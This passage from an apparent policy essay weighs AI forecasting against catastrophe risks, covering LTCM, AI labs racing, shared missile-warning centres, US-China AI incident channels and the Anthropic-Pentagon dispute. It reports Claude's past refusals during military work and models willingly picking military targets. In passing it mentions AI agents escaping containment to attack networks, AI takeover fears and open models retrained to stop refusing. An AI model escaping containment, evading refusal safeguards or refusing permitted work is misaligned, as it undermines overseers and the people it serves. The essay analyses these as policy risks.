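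Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel prizewinners, made bets like this. It had about $4.8 billion of capital at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long Term Capital Management*, and its assets were more than 25 times as large. Russia defaulted on its debt that August, many of LTCM's positions lost money at the same time, and within weeks the fund had lost most of its capital. At a 1999 U.S. House hearing, the committee's chairman said it had taken the New York Federal Reserve and 14 banks to keep the fund solvent and protect the financial system.

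Model error caused much of the failure of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, found that the fund had severely underestimated its risk because it relied on recent history and concentrated its bets. It also used the same estimates to measure risk and to choose positions. A program that searches for high returns at low stated risk tends to pick the trades whose risk it most underestimates. According to Jorion, LTCM ended up with positions that looked safe on recent data but were bets that nothing extreme would happen. Feridun (2005), in *Value at Risk*, also blames LTCM's failure mainly on its value-at-risk system.

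Incentives probably explain less of the partners' behaviour. Hedge-fund managers usually take a share of the profits without refunding losses, so a bad gamble can pay them well. But LTCM's partners had much of their own wealth in the fund and lost most of it, which suggests that they had misjudged the odds. The lenders had weaker reasons to be careful, because they were competing for LTCM's business. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that poor credit controls at banks and brokers had let the fund grow too large and borrow too much. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, identifies the main policy issue as how to limit excessive borrowing, which can spread one firm's problems to others.

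Banks had a stronger incentive to underestimate risk before the 2008 crisis. Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* explains that, from the end of 1997, regulators let commercial banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. A bank with a lower risk estimate could therefore hold less capital, borrow more and, in a good year, pay larger bonuses. If its bets failed badly enough, governments might have to rescue it.

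*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) attributes the models' failure in 2008 largely to "unknown unknowns", such as changes in regulation and market structure. This may understate the banks' responsibility, because a bank that knows its model can't foresee such changes can still borrow less.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the 2008 losses came from honest error rather than incentives, partly because a manager who profits from a low risk estimate has little reason to look for mistakes in it. The two can also combine. In early 2012, a JPMorgan office that had exceeded its risk limits adopted a new model that roughly halved its reported value at risk. The office kept adding to its positions and lost about $6 billion. A ministry that could launch an attack only if the forecast risk was below 5% would have a similar reason to keep adjusting the forecast.

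### AI developers that forecast disaster

Unlike LTCM's partners, who did not expect disaster, some AI developers think their technology could cause one and are building it anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned in October 2026 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

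In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet, and he calls for slower progress.

A company could not pay for a catastrophe on that scale. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a 15% risk of catastrophe in a model where states stop racing to superintelligence once the potential loss from a catastrophe outweighs the expected gain. In the example at the start of this section, a 15% risk would stop the state but not the firm. Stopping would also be expensive for Anthropic. It has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade and cannot cancel most of those agreements, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

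Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it makes AI safer than it would otherwise be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the company's good practices spread to its rivals, and that a pause is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too.

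Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 15% without Anthropic, and its example cuts that by a third, to 10%. If its participation also speeds up the race, and this raises the risk by half, the chance is back at 15%. Whether Anthropic should race therefore depends on a causal forecast. AI tools are least proven at this kind of forecast, and the people making it have a large financial interest in the answer. Forecasting a 10–25% chance of catastrophe does not by itself make Amodei reckless, since he may be right that Anthropic reduces the danger. If he is wrong, he is taking a terrible gamble because he has misjudged the odds.

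Competition makes it harder for any one company to stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that rational actors in a conflict might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. A company facing bankruptcy might reason similarly. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June, OpenAI and Anthropic called for a global slowdown in the same fortnight that they released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. OpenAI's chief executive says in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* that he doesn't know whether Anthropic's approach is safe, and that he thinks Anthropic doesn't really know what OpenAI is doing either.

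AI firms have shown some restraint since then. OpenAI ruled out selling shares in 2026, citing safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He reasons that if self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, the waits would add only 12 weeks.

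Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders can't check the training delay, and quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei also wants regulation, because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would protect large companies from new competitors.

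Threats of punishment can restrain firms after a small disaster. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to contain the experimental AI systems involved in a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disputes this, but says it had already moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. A lawsuit would be much less useful after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or killed the people who might sue.

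### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect led by Shoko Asahara, had far more money than most violent groups and included members with scientific training. In March 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Its earlier attempts to use biological weapons had caused no known deaths.

The sect's leaders often misjudged what would happen. In 1990, Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost badly. The leaders hoped the subway attack would disrupt an expected police raid, but the police raided the sect two days later and soon arrested most of them.

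Poor management probably also limited the harm Aum Shinrikyo did. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, found that the sect's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how members developed and assessed them. Followers had little reason to report failures to a leader who had ordered killings, and they prepared the subway attack in a hurry.

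Better foresight might therefore have deterred the sect's leaders, by showing them that the police response to the attack would ruin them, but honest assessments of the weapons programmes could also have made the sect more dangerous. Forecasting would not have supplied the technical skill the sect lacked, which was probably the more important limit and is what AI providers' restrictions mainly try to withhold. Even a forecast of ruin might not have stopped Asahara, who had prophesied an apocalyptic war and may have wanted to help bring it about. One unusually rich sect is not enough evidence to estimate how much other groups would gain from better planning.

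### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning people can cause a disaster if enough of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If they all want the common good but each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one person has to overrate it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

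AI developers could release a harmful model by mistake even if they all mean well. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will judge correctly. Suppose 20 well-meaning developers could each release a model that would do great harm, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Better foresight that cut each developer's chance of error to 1% would reduce this to 18%.

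The developers' errors would be correlated if they all relied on the same AI model for advice. The table shows the results if they share none, half or all of their errors. If they share half and each has a 5% error rate, bad advice from the shared model misleads all 20 at once 2.5% of the time, and each developer's own mistakes account for the rest of that developer's errors.

| Errors shared | At least one acts (5% each) | At least one acts (1% each) | At least half act (5% each) |
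|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 18% | About 1 in 90 million |
| Half | 42% | 10% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 1% | 5% |

In every row with a 5% error rate, one developer in 20 makes the mistake on average. Sharing a model makes it less likely that at least one developer makes the mistake, but much more likely that many make it together. Sharing therefore reduces the danger if a single release would do all the harm, but increases it if the harm depends on many actors making the same mistake, as when banks with similar models all sell at once.

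Shared errors also weaken the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose, a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. The developers could agree, for example, to release the model only if at least half of them thought it worthwhile. That would almost eliminate the danger if their errors were independent, but if they all shared the same errors, the chance of a release would still be 5%.

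Conformity can also prevent good actions. If a step would do great good but each of 20 people has only a 5% chance of recognising this, someone will take it 64% of the time when each is free to act alone, but almost never when half of them must agree. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity.

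Better foresight doesn't dissuade an actor who wants the harm. Suppose one of the 20 wants it, but his poor planning gives him only a 10% chance of success. If the other 19 each have an independent 5% chance of making the mistake, the total chance of disaster is 66%. Better tools that cut their chance of error to 1% without helping him would reduce the total to 26%. But if the same tools also raised his chance of success to 59%, the total would return to 66%. Even if the other 19 never made a mistake, the chance of disaster would still be 59%.

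## Shared warning centres and joint threat assessments between rivals

Rival governments can catch some of each other's mistakes if they compare what they see. The case for doing so rests largely on four false warnings of missile attack, in which one side's equipment indicated an attack that the other side knew it had not launched.

| Year | What the equipment reported | Cause | What exposed the error |
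|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | A training scenario running on a live computer | American satellites and radars showed no launches |
| 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip | Satellites and radars again showed nothing |
| 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight on clouds | A Soviet officer's doubts |
| 1995 | One missile near Norway, possibly from an American submarine | A research rocket studying the northern lights | Radar showed it was not heading for Russia |

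In 1979, American fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off before officers had finished checking a false warning of a missile attack. The president was not on board the command plane. In 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov had less information to check when his system reported incoming missiles. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles and knew the system was new. In 1995, Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase after Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, though analysts disagree about how seriously he took the threat. Norway had told Russia about the rocket weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew.

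Each country discovered these errors by itself. Better private forecasting might have made the officers more sceptical, but they could not have used it to find out what the other side's missile crews were doing, which the other side knew. AI makes the question more pressing. Messmer thinks AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide, but also that a false alarm could be devastating if nobody can follow the system's reasoning.

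### Why a denial is not enough

A government learns little by phoning its rival to ask whether it is attacking, because an attacker would also deny it. Suppose an alarm leaves Russian officers thinking there is a 40% chance of an American attack, and the United States then reports that it has launched nothing. Suppose also that it would send this report 99% of the time if it were innocent and 90% of the time if it were attacking. The officers' estimate should then fall only to 38%, which is still above the one-in-three threshold for striking first in Schelling's example.

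If the report comes with data that an attacker could fake only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 6%. A shared warning centre is therefore worth much more than a hotline only if each side can check the other's data. Deception is less of a concern when a third country launches the missile, since the United States would have little reason to lie to Russia about a Norwegian rocket.

Showing that nobody is preparing an attack is harder than showing that no attack is under way. Satellites can confirm that no missile is in the air, but a warning centre would not detect an order to fire one next week.

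### Written notices and a shared room

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988, one in the State Department in Washington and the other in the Soviet defence ministry in Moscow. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centres where officers from both countries would work together, but the governments settled for separate offices joined by a satellite link. Staff exchange written notices in standard formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before test-firing an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile. A radar crew that expects a test is less likely to mistake it for an attack, but such notices would not have helped with the false alarms caused by a faulty chip and by sunlight on clouds.

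The US-Russian Center for Y2K Strategic Stability came closer to what the senators wanted. Both governments worried that computers that stored the year as two digits might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999 and produce false warnings. About 20 Russian officers spent the turn of the year at an Air Force base in Colorado, watching American warning data alongside Americans, with telephone lines to Moscow. No false alarm occurred. The centre reportedly picked up short-range missiles that Russia was firing into Chechnya. Moscow knew what it had fired, so the Russian officers could check the American data.

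The Y2K centre had advantages that would be hard to repeat. It lasted only a few weeks, neither side blamed the other for the danger, and the data flowed mainly from the Americans to the Russians. It closed in January 2000. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) describes its successor, the Joint Data Exchange Center near Moscow, as building on the Y2K centre's success.

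### The centre that never opened

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced a plan to exchange warning data in September 1998, and the United States and Russia agreed on the details in a memorandum in June 2000. Its stated purpose was to limit the consequences of a false warning of missile attack (The White House, *The President's Trip to Europe*, 2000). According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side was to supply information from its warning systems about launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The centre would also keep the notices each side sent before a launch.

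*Strategic Weapons* (Cole, 2000), a brief note on a military news site, adds that the data would not identify which sensor had produced it, and that either side might make it less precise for security. This would have protected the satellites and radars but also made false data harder to detect. If the United States reported only that it saw nothing over the North Atlantic, Russia could not tell whether a satellite had covered the area.

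The centre first stalled because Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. In 2001, Pentagon official Philip Jamison told a seminar that the dispute "essentially boils down to diplomatic issues" and that testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled it within two months, Fox News reported. They did not meet that deadline. In 2007, the Arms Control Association wrote that a settlement had resolved such issues, but that Russian officials now opposed revealing sensitive details of their warning systems while the United States planned to put missile interceptors in Poland. But the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), a leaked cable, shows that lawyers were still negotiating liability in the summer of 2008.

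The two governments could probably have agreed on the tax bill in less than eight years if they had badly wanted the centre. The Y2K centre had avoided the tax problem because it used American equipment on an American base. Russia also had more to hide than the United States. It had lost radars when the Soviet Union broke up, and its satellites had gaps in their coverage, so it stood to gain the most from American data. But if it regularly failed to report launches that the Americans had seen, they could work out where Russia's coverage was missing. Even a government with no plans to attack anyone would have reason to be cautious about that.

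The United States and Russia both kept proposing shared warning centres. The National Academies list an American offer to share near-real-time warnings at centres in Moscow, near Brussels, or both. The Moscow Times (2012) described a permanent data link from Russian radars to a joint missile-threat centre. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

### A joint forecast of Iran's missiles

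Rivals can also assess the threat from a third country together. The dispute over the interceptors in Poland was partly about the threat from Iran, because Washington said they were meant for Iranian missiles and Moscow suspected they were meant for Russian ones. The EastWest Institute, a New York think tank, brought together American and Russian scientists and retired officials to assess Iran's nuclear and missile potential, and published their findings in May 2009.

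They estimated that Iran could build a simple nuclear device one to three years after deciding to, and that a missile able to carry a nuclear warhead 2,000 kilometres would take six to eight years. They saw no imminent threat from Iranian intercontinental missiles, and thought the planned defences would not work well against the missiles Iran was likely to have.

The forecast about long-range missiles held up well. In 2010 the Pentagon said Iran could test an intercontinental missile by 2015 with enough foreign help, but Iran did not test one by then. In 2025, American military intelligence still thought Iran would need until 2035 to develop a usable one if it tried. The medium-range forecast was also good about the missile itself. Iran tested one with about the predicted range and payload in 2017, though it had no known nuclear warhead to put on it.

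The estimate for a nuclear device is harder to score because it depended on Iran deciding to build one, and as far as anyone knows Iran never did. But by 2023 Iran had so much enriched uranium that an American official said the country could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. An estimate that was reasonable in 2009 would have been dangerously reassuring by then, so a joint assessment needs regular updates.

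The effect of the EastWest study on policy is unclear. In September 2009, Barack Obama cancelled the plan for Poland, citing new intelligence that Iran's long-range missiles were developing more slowly than expected. His reasoning agreed with the study but need not have come from it. The following year NATO and Russia agreed on an official joint assessment of missile threats, but could not agree on how to run a joint defence. Despite the shared assessment, Moscow still wanted guarantees that the defences would never threaten its own missiles.

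### Shared assessments of AI

The *International AI Safety Report* is a similar attempt for advanced AI. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the independent experts who write it. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. Russia did not nominate anyone. According to Time magazine, the United States did not back the second edition, in February 2026.

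The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it might cause, but makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments with opposing interests to take part. Neither side has to reveal secrets because the report relies mostly on published research. For the same reason, it can't show how close an American or Chinese laboratory is to a dangerous system that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

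### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China began talking more directly about AI in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip export controls out of the proposal. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), the first meeting was part of the two countries' existing trade talks. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

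An AI incident could be harder to explain to a rival than a missile test. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a safety test and broke into a Chinese power company's network. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The best proof might be the American company's records of what the agents did, but those could also reveal what its newest model can do and how to break into its systems.

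The governments would also have to decide what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo expects that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be one trigger. He points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold with the other and find technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce many trivial reports, while a high one might leave the channel unused until a crisis, when nobody would have practised using it.

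Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that both governments had confirmed a second round of talks for 27 November. But in December, citing the South China Morning Post, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, it said, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November summit in Shenzhen.

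The Shenzhen summit produced some promises. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work in practice. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

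China may have the same reason for caution that Russia had. Some Chinese researchers fear that American AI will make China's nuclear missiles easier to find, according to a review of more than 100 Chinese studies described by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, relaying The New York Times. China has about 620 warheads and depends partly on hiding them, so it will not want to share data that shows where they are or what its sensors can detect. Exchanges about civilian AI accidents are easier because they need not involve its nuclear forces.

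The Chinese and American armed forces already have more routine contacts. They held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and later reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes building on such talks with an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. States would share information about military systems that use machine learning. They could then learn to use a communication channel during less frightening incidents, such as a collision between two drones, rather than during a suspected missile attack.

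### When a rival's warning is true

A government may dismiss even an accurate warning if it comes from a rival. In December 2017, Putin phoned Trump to thank him for a CIA tip that had helped Russia stop a planned attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States sent Russia another warning of an imminent terrorist plot, but by then the two countries were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. RFE/RL reports that Putin dismissed it as "blackmail" intended to destabilise Russian society. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall on the edge of Moscow.

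The United States had no obvious reason to invent the plot, and Russia would have lost little by acting on the warning. But in a nuclear crisis, a message that a radar alarm was false would come from the country suspected of attacking. Officers who had worked beside their counterparts for years might be more willing to believe it, which is an argument for a permanent, jointly staffed centre over a channel that opens only in emergencies.

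### Why an attacker might join

An aggressive government could have good reasons to join a warning centre. Membership would make it look peaceful and help it learn what its rival can see. It could also send accurate data for years so that its rival would believe one crucial false report. Double agents used a similar method before the Normandy landings, giving Germany true information to make their lies believable.

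An aggressive government might also have an honest reason to join a shared warning centre. A government that plans to attack still doesn't want a faulty chip to start a nuclear war. A centre can therefore prevent accidents even if one of its members is dangerous, as long as the other doesn't treat membership as proof of good intentions.

How much a state reveals about its intentions by joining or refusing depends on what the centre demands. The table compares a centre that asks for little with one that asks for data that would be hard to fake and would expose military secrets. It assumes that one state in ten is planning an attack, and the shares that join are also assumptions.

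| | Peaceful states that join | Attackers that join | Chance that a member is planning an attack | Chance that a state that refuses is planning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undemanding centre | 95% | 80% | 9% | 31% |
| Demanding centre | 60% | 20% | 4% | 18% |

Joining the undemanding centre barely lowers the original 10% estimate that a state is planning an attack, while refusing triples it. Joining the demanding centre lowers the estimate more, but refusing raises it less, because many peaceful states also have secrets to protect. In both cases, most states that refuse are not planning an attack.

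Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, a state can ask another to explain unusual military activity. In April 2021, Ukraine asked Russia about the troops near the Ukrainian border, and Russia would not attend the meeting that followed. Russia did not invade that spring. Ukraine asked again in February 2022, and Russia again gave no explanation, then invaded within two weeks. The second refusal was a reason for more concern, but after what happened in 2021, nobody could treat it as proof that Russia would invade.

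A state that stops sharing information may reveal more than one that never shared any, because it had already accepted the loss of secrecy. In 2023, Russia stopped sending the notices required by New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep giving notice of missile tests under the 1988 agreement. That looked more like an attempt to pressure Washington than preparation for a nuclear attack. New START expired in February 2026 without an agreed successor that included China (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). The two sides now have fewer notices to exchange, so each has fewer chances to detect that the other has stopped sending them.

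## Who gets the tools, and how they could be designed to favour prevention

A shared warning centre stops being useful when one side stops sending data. Other proposals need less cooperation from a dangerous government, and some need none. A useful comparison considers whether each proposal would change what an aggressive actor could gain by attacking, and whether the actor could refuse or evade it. The table ranks the main proposals from most to least dependent on the aggressor's consent.

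| Proposal | Does it need the aggressor's consent? | How could the aggressor avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious settings and fuller forecasts in its own software | Yes | Switch them off |
| Terms of use | Mostly, because the supplier may not see what it does | Break them quietly or change supplier |
| Withholding the best tools | No | Use an open model or build its own |
| Public forecasts and track records | No | Dismiss them, or hide the evidence they need |
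| Early access for defenders | No | Pass as a defender, or strike before they are ready |
| Survivable forces and resilient infrastructure | No | Pick a weaker target |

### Cautious software

A planning system's instructions are the easiest thing to change about it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had one small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. The countries chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter tried lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and adding a few dozen words to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

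| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Told to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to consider how to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The de-escalation instruction also reduced nuclear actions to zero, though the original version produced only about six across all ten runs. The countries still escalated somewhat in every version. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the cautious countries achieved their goals, so nobody knows what they gave up by being cautious. They tested only one model, which they chose as a hard case because it had little safety training.

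Elbaum and Panter consider it an advantage that people with no technical background can make these changes for free, but a user could also undo any of them in a minute. A staff afraid of stumbling into war would keep the de-escalation instruction, so these settings are useful against accidents and some recklessness. They do not help against deliberate aggression, because a staff planning a surprise attack would delete the instruction.

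The same is true of what the forecasts cover. The ruler in the earlier example, who invaded after a correct forecast of the opening battles, might have stayed at peace if the software had also forecast the occupation. A forecast of harm to other people would not deter a ruler who doesn't care about them, but it might influence his allies or his parliament. A parliament could refuse to fund a war unless the request included forecasts of the aftermath and of deaths on both sides, and showed how much the models disagreed. The ruler could not then switch these forecasts off without losing the funding, unless he also controlled the parliament.

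### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells an AI system can forbid some uses in its contract. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much power this gives a supplier over a state. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

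In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law did not cover the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that they would never have a veto over it.

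On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, with up to six months to phase it out. The war on Iran began the next day, with Claude still in use.

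The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. Harris and Cho explain the mixed results in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In August, a California judge struck down one designation and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, partly because the government had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

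The appeals court split two to one. The law firm Steptoe writes in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority accepted that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, and thought this was enough even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority's evidence included earlier refusals by Claude, which Anthropic had since resolved.

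On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably grant it.

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Its contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while its annualised revenue in February was $14 billion. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the company says the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, a record for any company. A smaller supplier that depended on government contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

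The Pentagon also had alternatives. By May it had agreements with at least seven other AI companies to use their systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In September, Vincent reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026)). OpenAI, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This suggests that the Pentagon will accept some limits, but without the full contracts it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's.

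The dispute shows that a supplier can make a state spend months changing its software, but has little control over how the state uses it. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Neither of its two restrictions covered forecasting or campaign planning, so a state could have obeyed both and still used Claude to choose a date for an invasion. Even so, 17 former national security officials warned in a court filing that the appeals ruling could discourage other developers from setting limits (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

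Developers can also train models to refuse some requests. But the evaluation firm Vals AI found in November that leading models, including Anthropic's, often identified military targets in images when asked, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to build targeting software, and the company called the results "not acceptable". Strategic questions would be even harder to screen, because a journalist and an aggressor might both ask whether an ally's parliament will approve military aid.

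### Secrecy, open models and public forecasts

A developer could keep its best forecasting system secret, but secrecy limits an aggressor only until the aggressor finds a substitute. Open-weight models, which developers publish for download, make substitutes much easier to find. Anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't withdraw the copy or see how people use it. A general staff might prefer an open model anyway, because it could add secret information without showing it to a supplier. Restricting access to other models therefore mostly delays aggressors until an open model is good enough. Open models also help small states and independent testers, who may have no other way to get a strong system.

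Secrecy also gives an advantage to whoever keeps the secret. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that people with the best tools for working out what is true could use them to gain money or political power, and then stay ahead. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) suggests it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Releasing the tools widely would achieve this, but it would also equip more aggressors. The scaling argument described earlier gives only limited reason to expect defenders to gain more in the end.

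Private foresight is more dangerous than public foresight when the target could use the forecast to defend itself. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 from victory and lose 1 from defeat, and its planning system finds a route that raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. If the route stays secret, attacking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If someone publishes the route and the target has a better than even chance of blocking it in time, the attacker's chance of winning falls below 50% and the expected value becomes negative. But if the target has no troops to spare, publication only reveals the weakness to its other neighbours. An independent forecaster who found the route would therefore do better to warn the target before publishing, as researchers often do with software flaws.

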